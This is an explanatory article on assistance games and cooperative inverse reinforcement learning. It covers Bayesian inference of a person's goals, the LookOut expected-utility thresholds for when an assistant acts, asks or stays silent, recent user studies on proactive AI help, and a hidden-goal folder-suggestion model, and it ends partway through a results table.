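# Assistance games: how an AI agent infers a person's preferences and chooses what to do for them

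## What an assistance game is

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a machine that works for a person without knowing, at the start, what the person wants. The two players, the person and the assistant, receive the same reward, which depends on a goal that only the person knows. The assistant has to work out the goal from what the person does and says, and it usually has to begin helping before it is sure. Many papers call the assistant a "robot", but it can also be software, such as a program that sorts email.

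Computer scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, introduced assistance games in 2016 under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), and both names remain in use. Hadfield-Menell (2021), one of that group, sets three conditions in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*. The person and the machine share the objective of doing as well as possible by the person, only the person knows that objective, and the machine can learn about it by watching what the person does. If the machine knew the objective, helping would be an ordinary planning problem. If it had interests of its own, it would resemble an employee who needs the right incentives, which economists study as the principal–agent problem.

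The model describes a problem but does not specify how to build a machine that solves it. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about risks from AI, Hadfield-Menell said assistance games are primarily an analytical tool. Researchers can use them to analyze how well a person and a machine do together when each follows a given policy, a rule for what to do in each situation.

### Wanting coffee and making coffee

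The model builds on an older idea, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). In ordinary planning, an agent starts with a reward function, which scores outcomes by how much someone wants them, and looks for actions that score well. In IRL, the agent instead starts with observed actions, assumes they were roughly the best available, and looks for the reward function that would make them so.

A robot built on IRL alone watches a person, infers their reward function, and then maximises that function as if it were its own. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) objected to this in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* because people's behaviour in the morning often shows a desire for coffee, and "we don't want the robot to want coffee". On AXRP, Hadfield-Menell described a naive robot that watches somebody get up, wash their face and drink coffee, and the next day washes its own face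 and tries to drink coffee itself. A useful robot would have the coffee ready while the person is still washing.

The solution is to give the assistant one fixed goal, maximizing the person's reward, and have it use everything it learns to work out how to do that. The assistant then treats a preference for coffee as a fact about the person rather than a desire of its own. If the person switches to tea, the assistant's tasks change but its goal stays the same.

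An assistant that "chooses its own goals" in this sense chooses its tasks, not its purposes. It might boil water, grind beans, ask a question or do nothing for now, and each task is worth doing only as far as it raises the reward the person can expect. Stuart Russell, the senior figure in the Berkeley group, wrote in Scientific American that such a machine "has no purpose of its own", not even an innate desire to protect itself. In most AI systems, people write down a fixed objective and the machine optimises it. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) treats this as an extreme special case of assistance, sound only where people can state everything relevant completely and correctly. They can do this for a board game but not for a medical treatment, because nobody knows in advance how the patient, the family and the hospital weigh the outcomes.

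### Belief and the human model

What the assistant knows about the goal takes the form of a belief: a probability for each goal the person might have. Papers write θ for the goal. When the person does something, the assistant updates its belief by Bayes' rule. It multiplies the probability of each goal by the chance that a person with that goal would have acted in this way, then rescales the results so that they add up to one:

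$$P(\theta \mid a) = \frac{P(a \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} P(a \mid \theta')\,P(\theta')}$$

The factor $P(a \mid \theta)$ is the human model, an assumption about how somebody with a given goal behaves. The strictest version has people always pick the best action for their goal. That version is brittle, because a single slip would rule out the true goal for good. Most papers therefore assume that people are Boltzmann-rational: they choose better actions more often, but not always. If $R(a;\theta)$ is the value of action $a$ to a person with goal $\theta$, then

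$$P(a \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{\beta R(a;\theta)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta R(a';\theta)}}$$

The parameter β represents how reliably the person chooses the best action. At β = 0 they choose at random, so their behaviour gives the AI no information about their preferences. As β grows, the probability that they choose the best action approaches 1. At values in between, they make serious mistakes less often than minor ones.

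This formula covers many kinds of behaviour. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that a machine can read almost anything a person does as a choice, given the options the person had and what each would have meant for the machine's own conduct. For example, someone who hits a robot's off switch could have left it alone. Pressing the switch makes the robot stop where it is, and leaving it alone lets the robot carry on, so the person must have preferred that the robot stop rather than do whatever it was about to do. The robot can use what it learns about the reward function long afterwards. It can interpret spoken instructions, a shove to its arm or a row of shoes lined up by the door in the same way. But the set of options is often unobserved, and as Jeon and colleagues acknowledge, a machine that guesses the wrong set can infer the wrong reward.

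### Coffee or tea

Suppose a person wants either coffee or tea, and the assistant starts with a probability of 1/2 for each. The person takes the milk out of the fridge. According to the human model, they would do this with probability 0.8 if they wanted coffee and 0.4 if they wanted tea. Under Bayes' rule, coffee gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and tea gets 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Dividing coffee's weight by the sum of the two gives a new probability of 0.4/0.6, or 2/3, that the person wants coffee.

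The assistant has time for one task. Grinding beans is worth +3 if the person wants coffee and −1 if they want tea. Boiling water is worth +2 either way. If the assistant assigns probability $p$ to the person wanting coffee, grinding is worth $3p - (1-p) = 4p - 1$ on average, which is better than boiling water only when $p$ is above 0.75.

| Task | If coffee | If tea | Average at p = 1/2 | Average at p = 2/3 | Average at p = 0.8 |
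|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grind beans | +3 | −1 | 1.00 | 1.67 | 2.20 |
| Boil water | +2 | +2 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

So the assistant boils water, even though coffee is now twice as likely as tea, because it weighs both goals by their probability. A machine that served only the most likely goal would have ground the beans, and one time in three the person would have wanted tea. If the person had also reached for a tall mug, and that action too had a probability of 0.8 for someone who wants coffee and 0.4 for someone who wants tea, the probability of coffee would have risen to 0.8 and the assistant would have ground the beans.

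Taking averages like this is enough when the assistant acts once and learns nothing afterwards. Russell points out that it fails when more evidence about the person's preferences may arrive, because the assistant then has to consider what it could know later and which actions would still be open to it. Computer scientists call this kind of problem a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The decision-maker acts over a series of steps and sees only part of the state of the world, and each action can affect both what happens and what there is to learn. In an assistance game, the unseen part is the person's goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the two-player game reduces to a POMDP with one decision-maker, and that the best pair of policies needs only the visible state and the assistant's current belief, so the assistant can forget the milk as long as it remembers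 the 2/3. The problem is still hard because the number of possible plans in a POMDP grows exponentially with the number of steps ahead.

### Where the model comes from

Assistance games draw on work that began well before 2016. One source is user modelling, the study of programs that keep a running picture of a user's goals and skills. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 2013; first presented in 1998) describes a Microsoft project, begun in 1993, that estimated what Excel users needed and led to the Office Assistant of 1997. A second source is plan recognition, which infers people's goals from their actions, usually using a library of known plans. *A New Model of Plan Recognition* (Goldman, Geib and Miller, 2013; first presented in 1999) traces the field's modern form to a 1986 article by Kautz and Allen, who looked for the smallest set of plans that would explain everything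 observed. Later researchers used Bayes' rule to account for some plans being more common than others. According to the survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017), the vast majority of such methods assume that the person does not know anyone is watching. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Russell proposed in 1998 and developed with Andrew Ng in 2000, makes much the same assumption. Russell's group at Berkeley then made the person a second player, who knows about the assistant and has a reason to make themselves understood. The group is still extending the model. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) lets the person's preference change from round to round and gives both players efficient learning rules. Over many rounds, these rules earn at least about 63 per cent of what the best fixed pair of policies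 would have earned. The paper also proves that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false.

### Three things the assistant does not know

In the kitchen example, the only unknown is which drink the person wants. A working assistant is also uncertain about whether the person wants help with the drink and how reliably their behaviour shows either preference.

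What a person doesn't do can also be evidence of what they want. Goldman and colleagues imagine an operator on a space station who opens a panel and starts a generator. Both steps fit a plan to increase power and a plan to make more oxygen. The longer the operator goes without switching on the oxygen generator, the more likely the power plan becomes. But Bayes' rule only moves probability among the goals on the assistant's list. Hadfield-Menell describes a coffee machine that learns to correct its sleepy owner's ordering mistakes. The owner usually orders rich drinks but occasionally picks a lighter one to stay within a weekly calorie budget. Because that goal isn't on its list, the machine treats the lighter orders as mistakes and ends up serving only rich drinks, no matter how many orders it observes.

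Even if the assistant is certain that a person wants coffee, the person might prefer to make it alone. In principle, the reward function can include this preference as a penalty for interfering, but the assistant needs different evidence to infer it, and mistakes about it cause different harms. Before building their system, Horvitz and colleagues had human experts in a separate room watch the screens of people working in Excel and type advice to them. The experts could often identify a user's goal, though seldom with confidence. Their bad advice was harmful because users took it seriously, even though they knew the help system was experimental, and many began trying whatever feature it mentioned. The experts saw this, concluded that they had guessed right, and gave more advice based on the same mistake. With practice they offered less advice and hedged it more ("if you are trying to do x,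 then..."). The project went on to infer separately how likely a user was to need help and what type of help they needed.

The assistant can also be wrong about how behaviour relates to goals. Russell gives the example of a chess player who loses. A machine that assumed perfect rationality might well conclude that the player wanted to lose. Smaller errors can also change which task the assistant picks. In the kitchen example, the figures 0.8 and 0.4 follow from β = 1 if, for a coffee drinker, taking out the milk is worth 1.39 more than leaving it, and for a tea drinker, 0.41 less. An assistant that set β to 2 would get 0.94 and 0.31 from the same values. Seeing the person take out the milk would then raise its belief in coffee to just over 0.75, and it would grind the beans. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found, in theory and in experiments, that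 overestimating β is especially harmful, and that estimating it from the person's behaviour avoids much of the trouble.

It is less clear how far that remedy goes. The same paper reports that a Boltzmann model with a fitted β can approximate many known human biases. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) argues that people err in consistent ways that random noise does not capture, and proposes a richer human model. It also argues that if a model cannot account for what people do when their reward is known, it cannot be used to recover the right reward from behaviour alone. That seems a fair test of any human model, whichever side is right about the biases.

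A person can act perfectly and still leave a robot unsure of their goal. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, analyse a person and a robot who take turns building one of two shapes out of blocks. At one point the shape the person wants needs a block at the side, while the other shape allows a block at the side or on top. The person puts the block at the side. A robot that assumes the person plays perfectly and is working alone gives this move probability 1 under the true goal and 1/2 under the other, so its belief $b$ in the true goal rises to $2b/(1+b)$. The robot switches to the right shape only if this belief exceeds 1/2. If $b$ starts below 1/3, no move available to the person can raise it above 1/2, and the robot finishes the wrong shape.

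The same ambiguity affects evidence about whether help is welcome. In Horvitz and colleagues' model, a user is more likely to pause after a burst of activity if they would welcome assistance or if something unrelated has distracted them. A program with only mouse and keyboard input has to infer which explanation is correct.

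## LookOut: deciding whether to offer help

The text of an email can be better evidence of what a person wants than a pause in their typing. Someone who has just read "lunch on Thursday?" may well open a calendar next. In the late 1990s Microsoft Research built LookOut around this observation. The program ran alongside Outlook, the company's mail and calendar software, and checked for messages that might lead to an appointment. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Eric Horvitz (1999) explained how it chose between opening the calendar itself, asking the user first and doing nothing.

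LookOut had only one goal to consider, whereas Lumière, the project behind the Office Assistant, had to weigh many. The reader of a message either wants to schedule something (or check their calendar) or doesn't, so the decision fits into a few lines of algebra. This is close to the smallest possible assistance game, with two possibilities for what the user wants and one move for the assistant. It is also incomplete as a game, because the model treats the user as somebody reading their mail and ignores any reason they might have to make their wishes clear.

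### From an email to a probability

LookOut worked in two stages. In the first, a text classifier used the header, subject and body of the open message to estimate the probability that the user would want the calendar. The classifier was a linear support vector machine, which learns a weight for each feature of a text so that the weighted sum separates two kinds of example as cleanly as possible. Horvitz's team trained it on about 1,000 messages, half relevant to scheduling and half not.

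The second stage ran only if the program had decided to help. It searched the message for a date and time, interpreting words like "tomorrow" relative to the day the message was sent. Then it opened an appointment form, filled in what it had found and left the user to correct and save it. If it could not find a specific time, it opened the calendar at the most likely day, week or month. Horvitz recommends more generally that an uncertain assistant do less but do it correctly. This design also made mistakes easier to correct, because a user taken to the wrong hour was still close to the right page of the calendar.

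When LookOut asked first, it used either an ordinary dialog box or an animated character that spoke and listened for replies such as "sure", "not now" and "go away". If no reply came, the character made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. Its wait depended on the probability that the user wanted the service, and was longer if the microphone picked up a "hmm".

### Three options, two thresholds

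Let $G$ stand for the user having the goal, and let $p$ be its probability given the message. Each option has two possible outcomes, one if the user has the goal and one if not, and each outcome has a utility $u$, a number for how good it is for the user. Writing $A$ for acting, $D$ for asking (Horvitz's "dialog") and $\neg A$ for silence, the expected utilities are

$$EU(A) = p\,u(A,G) + (1-p)\,u(A,\neg G)$$

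$$EU(D) = p\,u(D,G) + (1-p)\,u(D,\neg G)$$

$$EU(\neg A) = p\,u(\neg A,G) + (1-p)\,u(\neg A,\neg G)$$

Each of these is a straight line when plotted against $p$, and the best option at any $p$ is the one whose line is highest there. The line for acting is usually the steepest, because acting is the best option for a user who wants the appointment and the worst for one who doesn't. The line for silence is the flattest, and the slope for asking is in between.

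The thresholds are the points where the lines cross. Take a bolder option $X$ and a more cautious option $Y$, set their expected utilities equal and solve for $p$:

$$p^* = \frac{u(Y,\neg G)-u(X,\neg G)}{[u(Y,\neg G)-u(X,\neg G)]+[u(X,G)-u(Y,G)]}$$

The numerator is what the bolder option loses if the user doesn't have the goal. The second bracket in the denominator is what the bolder option gains if they do. So the threshold is the loss divided by the loss plus the gain, and the bolder option is better whenever $p$ is above the threshold.

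Suppose that acting is worth 10 if the user wants it and −10 if not, asking is worth 7 and −2, and silence is worth 0 either way. These numbers are only illustrative. Horvitz uses utilities from 0 to 1, but stretching or shifting the scale doesn't change the thresholds. The 7 can be read as 10 points for the finished appointment minus 3 for the trouble of answering a question first. Compared with silence, asking gains 7 if the user wants the appointment and loses 2 if not, so the lower threshold is 2/9, or about 0.22. Compared with asking, acting gains 3 if the user wants it and loses 8 if not, so the upper threshold is 8/11, or about 0.73. LookOut should therefore stay silent below 0.22, ask between 0.22 and 0.73, and act above 0.73.

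If the penalty for an unwanted question is 5 instead of 2, the lower threshold rises to 5/12, about 0.42, and the upper one falls to 5/8, about 0.63.

| Probability of the goal | Act | Ask, if an unwanted question costs 2 | Best option | Ask, if an unwanted question costs 5 | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −8.0 | −1.1 | Silence | −3.8 | Silence |
| 0.3 | −4.0 | 0.7 | Ask | −1.4 | Silence |
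| 0.5 | 0.0 | 2.5 | Ask | 1.0 | Ask |
| 0.7 | 4.0 | 4.3 | Ask | 3.4 | Act |
| 0.9 | 8.0 | 6.1 | Act | 5.8 | Act |

As its questions become more annoying, an assistant eventually stops asking and either does nothing or acts without permission, depending on how likely the user is to want help. It does nothing at a probability of 0.3 but acts at 0.7, because the chance of avoiding a bad action no longer justifies the annoyance of asking. Once the penalty for an unwanted question reaches 7, the thresholds for asking and for acting meet at 0.5, and asking is never better than both acting and doing nothing.

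The utilities also depend on the situation. An unwanted appointment form does more harm to somebody concentrating on another task. If that outcome is worth −20 instead of −10, the threshold for acting rises from 0.73 to 0.86. A user in a hurry loses more when LookOut doesn't offer needed help. If silence is worth −5 to a user who wanted the appointment, LookOut should start asking at a probability of 0.14. Horvitz adds that a larger screen makes an unneeded window less annoying, which lowers the threshold for acting.

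LookOut came with default utilities, but users could enter their own or set the two thresholds directly. Horvitz points out that anyone who sets a threshold is implicitly weighing gains against losses. For example, a user who sets the threshold for acting at 0.9 treats the loss from an unwanted action as nine times the gain from a wanted one, both measured relative to asking.

### How LookOut learned when to step in

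LookOut kept collecting examples after installation. If a user read a message and opened the calendar within a set time, the program stored the message as relevant to scheduling. Otherwise, it stored the message as irrelevant. Users could choose how often the program retrained its classifier on these examples. Microsoft Research calls this "streaming supervision" on its page for *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*. The user's ordinary work supplies the labels, so nobody has to mark messages by hand.

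LookOut learned when to offer help in a similar way. Horvitz's team measured how long several users spent on a message before they opened the calendar by hand. The delay increased with message length along an S-shaped curve, staying short for brief messages, rising steeply for medium ones and levelling off for long ones. LookOut used a default curve from these studies to wait until the user had probably finished reading before offering help. It could also fit a curve to one person's habits.

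Neither method can distinguish somebody who likes to arrange their own week from somebody who would be glad of the help, because both people produce the same labels. The labels also miss people who read a message in the morning and deal with it after lunch. The program learned only about $p$ and timing, however many messages it stored. The utilities stayed as the designer or the user had set them. The 1999 paper doesn't report a trial of whether people were better off with LookOut than without it.

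The costs in the formula were therefore informed guesses. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 now give some idea of what they contain.

### Help that suggests incompetence

Unrequested help can waste people's time, but it can also suggest to them that they can't do their own job, which psychologists call self-threat. *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (Harari and Amir, 2025) studied this effect in two experiments. In the first, 761 full-time workers in the United States imagined preparing a presentation for a client. Either they asked for help or a helper offered it unprompted, and the helper was either ChatGPT or a colleague called Taylor. They then rated statements such as "This helper makes me question my competence".

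Unprompted help scored higher on self-threat than requested help, averaging 2.76 against 2.10, but most of that difference came from Taylor. For ChatGPT alone, the scores were 2.70 and 2.37, a gap of about a quarter of a standard deviation, which accounts for less than 1 per cent of the variation in the answers. Unprompted help was about as threatening from ChatGPT as from Taylor, but requested help was more threatening from ChatGPT (2.37 against 1.83), so people didn't feel entirely comfortable with the AI even when they had asked for its help.

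The second experiment, with 571 workers, is more relevant to LookOut. Harari and Amir compared an assistant that helped on request with one that offered help and waited for an answer, and one that delivered a draft presentation without asking. Self-threat averaged 2.47 for help on request, 2.93 for the offer and 2.84 for the unrequested draft. The last two did not differ significantly. Willingness to accept the help was 5.38 for help on request, 4.88 for the offer and 5.08 for the unrequested draft, so if anything the offer did slightly worse than the unrequested draft.

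In the formula, this harm to users' pride lowers the value of both acting and asking, even for a user who would benefit from the help. Suppose it takes 2 points off all four utilities for acting and asking. The threshold between asking and acting stays at 0.73, because the values of both drop by the same amount, but the threshold between silence and asking doubles from 0.22 to 0.44. A confirmation prompt still protects users from actions they would have to undo, but this evidence suggests it does little to protect their pride.

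These are the largest samples among the recent experiments, but the participants only imagined the help and never saw a draft that might have saved them an hour. Harari and Amir chose a client presentation because competence matters there and other people will see the result. The drop in willingness may be smaller for a task like filing expenses. The evidence that self-threat leads people to reject help is also weaker than the evidence from comparing conditions, since the researchers measured self-threat without varying it separately. Going by their coefficients, self-threat accounts for roughly 0.2 of the half-point drop in willingness that came with an offer.

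### The wrong moment

In *Oops, Not Now*, Li, Maram and colleagues (2026) added an adviser called PEARL to *Parallel*, a puzzle game that teaches parallel programming. Players place signals and link them so that several processes can run at once without colliding. PEARL used a language model to comment on a player's board, drawing on expert notes and other players' solutions. By default, it produced a message every time the player made a new link, with no pause between messages. It did this without using the formula, which is equivalent to setting LookOut's threshold for acting at zero.

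Ten people with computer science degrees played one level with PEARL and another with a display that showed other players' solutions but gave no advice. At least five minimised or abandoned PEARL. Average frustration was 56.5 with PEARL and 43.2 with the display, although overall workload was about the same. Four players complained about interruptions. One said that PEARL gave feedback after every change "even though you haven't finished your updates", and another read a message about a piece that was no longer on the board.

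Most of these complaints concern $u(A,\neg G)$, the utility of acting when the user doesn't want help, in the middle of a move, when $p$ is low. But for some players, even a correct and well-timed answer could have negative value, because they wanted to solve the puzzle themselves. One objected that PEARL "was telling me the answer before I asked it", and two felt that unrequested help spoiled the fun. Several of the players who disliked the interruptions found the same explanations useful when they asked for them.

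Ten people are too few to quantify any of this, and the two tools differed in much more than timing. Some players found PEARL's advice generic, which would have annoyed them whenever it came. Still, the complaints about interruption are specific enough that adding a cooldown between messages seems an obvious first fix.

### Offers that are easy to ignore

An assistant can offer help often if unwanted offers barely disturb the user. *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (Zhang, Davis and colleagues, 2026), a study by Cornell University and Google DeepMind, tried this with 16 employees of a large software company over one week of their own writing. Each participant set up a few AI "partners", such as one that looked for missing evidence, and described when each should step in. The program checked for an opportunity when the writer paused, finished a sentence or selected some text.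 If a partner's conditions were met, a small tag appeared at the side of the page. Clicking it revealed a suggestion, phrased as a question. If the writer kept typing, the tag faded after 15 seconds.

Writers ignored 58 per cent of the 1,100 tags, but they rated the help 8.1 out of 10 for helpfulness and 7.9 for timeliness. In interviews, they said the size, position and fading of the tags kept them from being intrusive.

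They ignored 64 per cent of the tags that appeared after a pause, 56 per cent of those after a sentence and 35 per cent of those after a text selection. Pauses were as ambiguous here as they had been for Lumière. Selecting text is a much clearer sign that someone wants help, and is close to a request.

These rates allow a rough calculation. Treat a tag as LookOut's question and an opened tag as a question the writer wanted. Writers opened 36 per cent of tags after a pause, 44 per cent after a sentence and 65 per cent after a selection. With the illustrative utilities above, asking pays from 22 per cent upwards if an unwanted question costs 2, so all three triggers are good enough. If it costs 5, the threshold is 42 per cent, and the program should stop offering help after pauses. The same predictions can thus justify an offer as a fading tag and rule it out as a pop-up window. (Opening a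 tag is an imperfect sign of wanting help, as people also open things out of curiosity.)

The writers' comments fit poorly with the experiments on self-threat. One said the questions gave "the impression that I have still everything under control". A plausible explanation is that the writers had designed their partners themselves and had said when they should speak, so the help was closer to requested help than an unprompted message from ChatGPT would be. They also received real suggestions, whereas Harari and Amir's participants only imagined them. But the 16 writers already used AI for writing every day or every week, so they were receptive to AI help. The study also had no comparison group, and its 1,100 tags are not independent observations.

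Spoken help is harder to ignore. *Jarvis* (2026) describes an agent that joins group discussions and can either speak up directly or raise a virtual hand first. Ratings for "not intrusive" rose from 3.57 to 4.70 when it raised its hand. The hand-raising version always came second, so some of the improvement may reflect people getting used to the agent. Ratings of whether it spoke at an appropriate moment hardly changed, which suggests that raising a hand made badly timed contributions less disruptive but didn't improve the timing.

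### Who sets the thresholds

SpotMe, a research prototype for people exploring a data dashboard, is close to a modern LookOut. A language model receives screenshots, speech and mouse activity every 15 seconds and chooses between staying silent, asking and assisting. It considers how strong the evidence is, how much the help would add, what harm silence might do and what harm an intervention might do if the model has misread the situation. Khan, Ali and Huang (2026), in *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI*, began with a version in which a researcher secretly played the assistant for 14 people. Judging when to help was hard even for the researcher, who could watch each person's screen and hear them think aloud. Participants took up only 38 of the researcher's 70 unprompted contributions.

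Sixteen other people then tried the automatic version for about 90 minutes and chose how much it could do on its own in future. An "Ask" setting allowed it to ask but never to assist directly, which is equivalent to setting LookOut's upper threshold to 1. Seven people chose to allow direct assistance, four chose "Ask", two chose to keep it silent until they requested help, and three said it depended on the circumstances.

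Their reasons correspond to different terms in the formula. One person who allowed direct help expected to find it "tedious and annoying" to answer a question each time, and would rather ignore help they didn't need. For them, a question was worse than an unwanted answer. Those who chose "Ask" wanted to finish a thought before any help arrived. One who chose silence still wanted SpotMe to interrupt if they were completely misinterpreting the data, which reflects $u(\neg A,G)$, how bad silence is when help is needed. Two people preferred direct help with unfamiliar material and questions once they knew their way around, so even one person's thresholds would have to change during a task.

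Before they saw a record of SpotMe's decisions, some participants mistook its silence for lag or thought it was waiting for a question. LookOut's formula doesn't include this drawback of staying silent. After seeing the record, all 16 participants agreed that knowing when SpotMe had stayed silent helped them understand it. They had used it for only one session, on a researcher's computer, so their final settings are a first reaction and may not last.

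A much larger survey found similar variety among schoolchildren. *Help Me, But Don't Track Me* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asked 330 secondary school students in China how a mathematics tutor should behave if it could detect that they were stuck. Fifty-two per cent wanted small hints first and stronger help only as needed. Twenty-four per cent wanted help only on request, 20 per cent welcomed unprompted reminders or assistance, and 3 per cent rejected unprompted help entirely. Students who expected unprompted help to be annoying were less likely to accept it, even after accounting for how useful and adaptive they thought it would be.

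A small hint is in effect a fourth option. Suppose it is worth 5 to a student who wants help and −1 to one who doesn't. With the other utilities as before, a hint is the best choice when the probability that the student wants help is between about 0.17 and 0.33. Within that range, LookOut would have stayed silent at the lower probabilities and asked at the higher ones. If the student is still stuck after the hint, the tutor also has better evidence for its next decision.

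### The cost of being watched

The students were less willing to share the evidence a tutor would need. About three quarters would let it use their problem-solving steps (74.5 per cent) or common mistakes (73.0 per cent), but only 55 per cent would share how long they had been stuck, and 35 per cent whether they were paying attention. This is consistent with when they wanted help. While 74 per cent wanted it when stuck halfway through a problem, only 23 per cent wanted it when distracted. Many already dealt with distraction themselves, for example by taking a break or listening to music.

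LookOut's formula has no term for the loss of privacy, and adding one to the three options would not help. Once the assistant has been watching, the loss is the same whether it acts, asks or stays silent, so it cancels out of the comparison. The loss matters in the earlier decision about what the assistant may observe. Better evidence moves $p$ closer to 0 or 1 and prevents some bad interruptions, and that benefit has to outweigh the loss of privacy.

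SpotMe let people decide separately what the program could observe and what it could do. Nine of the 16 participants left the screen, speech and mouse channels all on, but four of those nine restricted the program to asking or staying silent. Those four wanted it to follow their work and mostly keep quiet. However, the participants were looking at public data on somebody else's computer, so they had little to hide. One pointed out that if the program were used at home, a spouse might walk in and start talking about something personal. The students, for their part, had never used the tutor they were asked about.

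### Putting a price on interruption

In 1999, Horvitz assigned a separate utility to asking a question the user didn't want. *When Should the Agent Speak?* (An, 2026), a survey of always-on assistants such as those in smart glasses, finds that recent agents seldom do anything so explicit. The survey compares two bodies of research that hardly cite each other. Between 1999 and 2017, researchers carefully modeled the drawbacks of interrupting, but their assistants could do little to help after they interrupted. The agents of 2024 to 2026 can do a great deal, and their designers have rediscovered those drawbacks piecemeal. Some penalize false alarms, while others penalize mental effort, breaches of social norms or computing time.

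*PRISM* intervenes only when its estimate that the user will accept help exceeds a threshold similar to LookOut's, based on how harmful false alarms and missed help are. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) accounts for more in theory, using a single utility with separate weights for interruption, questions, mistaken actions and loss of privacy, but someone still has to choose the weights. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) gives an agent a limited budget of interruptions for each task. It also compares agents whose questions impose the same total burden, since two agents can ask the same number of questions but demand very different amounts of effort.

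An regards evaluation as the main obstacle, and the limits of existing tests support this view. *When Should AI Chime In?* (2026) reports that these tests typically mark a single correct moment to intervene, often in an artificial conversation. Such a test can count how often an agent misses that moment, but it can't measure whether speaking too early is worse than not speaking at all. Andrist, Bohus and colleagues (2026), who studied assistants that guide people through practical tasks, also argue for measures tailored to the application, and found important gaps in what current models can do.

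Mobile health has a better method. An app can decide at random whether to send a prompt at a given moment, then check a validated short-term outcome. Over many prompts, it learns which moments are good for prompting. A general-purpose assistant has no agreed outcome of this kind, so developers who want to train one by reinforcement learning have no trusted reward for good timing. One proposed benchmark includes an explicit penalty for interrupting. In an automated test on 131.5 hours of seeded labels, its scores separated the reference policies from one another, but only people can establish whether the scores also track how much an interruption bothers them.

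## A folder-finding assistant: choosing a useful step while the goal is hidden

LookOut made one decision for each email, but finding a folder takes several steps. A person who wants to save a file has one destination in mind, perhaps among hundreds, and clicks through the folders that lead to it. Each click is evidence of where they are heading. An assistant could save most of the clicks by offering the right folder at the start, but that is when it has the least evidence. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) treats this as a planning problem with a hidden goal. It is the full version of a 2007 paper, which appeared nine years before the Berkeley group introduced assistance games.

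### The hidden-goal model

Fern and colleagues call their model a hidden-goal Markov decision process. In an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP), the decision-maker sees the whole situation, or state, and the chances of what happens next depend only on that state and the action taken. A hidden-goal MDP has these parts:

- a set of states, such as which folder is open and which shortcuts are on the screen
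- a finite set of goals, such as the possible destinations, with a starting probability for each
- the actions open to the person and those open to the assistant, which usually include doing nothing
- rules for how each action changes the state
- a reward for each action, which can depend on the goal and always measures what is good for the person
- the person's policy, $\pi(a \mid s, g)$, which is the probability that a person with goal $g$ takes action $a$ in state $s$

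The person and the assistant take turns until the person reaches the goal. The assistant sees the states and the person's actions but never the goal, which stays the same throughout the task.

The policy π is the human model, and the assistant treats it as fixed. The person may be clumsy, but they don't change their behaviour to teach the assistant, whereas people in later assistance games can. The assistant can therefore treat the person as part of the environment and their next click as a chance event with known odds. Each of the 226 possible goal folders defines an ordinary MDP, and the assistant doesn't know which one it is in. Its problem is therefore a POMDP in which only the goal is hidden. After each click, the assistant updates its belief about the goal by Bayes' rule.

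The assistant also has to learn π. Fern and colleagues start with a Boltzmann-rational guess and give it as much weight as a certain number of observed actions. As the person completes tasks, observations gradually outweigh the guess, so the assistant can learn the person's habits, such as preferring one of two equally short routes.

### Why exact planning is out of reach

Even this simplified problem is too hard to solve exactly in general. Fern and colleagues proved that it is PSPACE-complete to decide whether any assistant policy can reach a given average reward within a limited number of steps. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest of those a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory and unlimited time, and computer scientists believe that none has a fast general solution. The result holds even if every action has a predictable effect, because the person's choices can still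 be random.

The proof turns a PSPACE-complete problem into a task for an assistant. Take a logical formula made of several clauses, such as "$x_1$ or $x_2$" and "not $x_1$ or not $x_2$". The person secretly picks one clause as their goal and sets $x_1$ by tossing a coin. The assistant then sets $x_2$ and earns a reward of 1 if the secret clause is true. It can always succeed here by making $x_2$ the opposite of $x_1$, which satisfies both clauses. When the person and the assistant take turns setting hundreds of variables, the assistant can be sure of the reward only if it can satisfy every clause however the coin tosses land. Deciding whether it can do so is the PSPACE-complete problem.

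Fern and colleagues describe such cases as "quite pathological", because the person's actions reveal practically nothing about the goal until it is too late to help. When someone is looking for a folder, almost every click gives evidence of which folder they want. The theorem rules out a fast method that works for every hidden-goal problem, but simple methods may still do well on the problems people actually have.

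### Three shortcuts to a folder

The folder predictor was an existing program that recommended three folders whenever somebody opened or saved a file. The file window started in the first recommended folder and showed the other two as shortcuts. The person needed no clicks if the first folder was right, and one click if the second or third was right.

Fern and colleagues' version begins by estimating the destination. It mixes the old program's prediction $P_0$, based on the person's past file use, with an equal chance for every folder:

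$$P(f) = \mu P_0(f) + (1-\mu)\frac{1}{226}$$

The weight μ is the share of past visits that went to a folder the person had used before. Early in a project, people open many new folders, so μ is low and the estimate is spread widely. Later, the estimate concentrates on familiar folders. The second term keeps folders the person has never used as possible goals. Without it, the program could never suggest one, whatever the evidence.

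Next, the assistant chooses its suggestions from about 5.6 million possible sets of three. It looks for the set that leaves the fewest clicks on average, which need not contain the most likely folder. Suppose it can make only one suggestion, and the folders March, April and May, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, sit inside a folder called Invoices. Starting in March takes no clicks if March is right and two if it is wrong (up to Invoices, then down again), or 1.2 on average. Starting in Invoices takes one click whichever month the person wants. So the assistant should suggest Invoices, even though the person certainly doesn't want to save the file there. March becomes the better suggestion only when its probability exceeds one half.

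If the person ignores the suggestions and opens another folder, the assistant updates its belief and suggests three more, whereas the old program predicted only once.

To test the new version, Fern and colleagues replayed 810 recorded requests to open or save files.

| | Predicts once | Predicts again after each click |
|---|---|---|
| Only folders used before, and those containing them | 1.37 clicks | 1.34 clicks |
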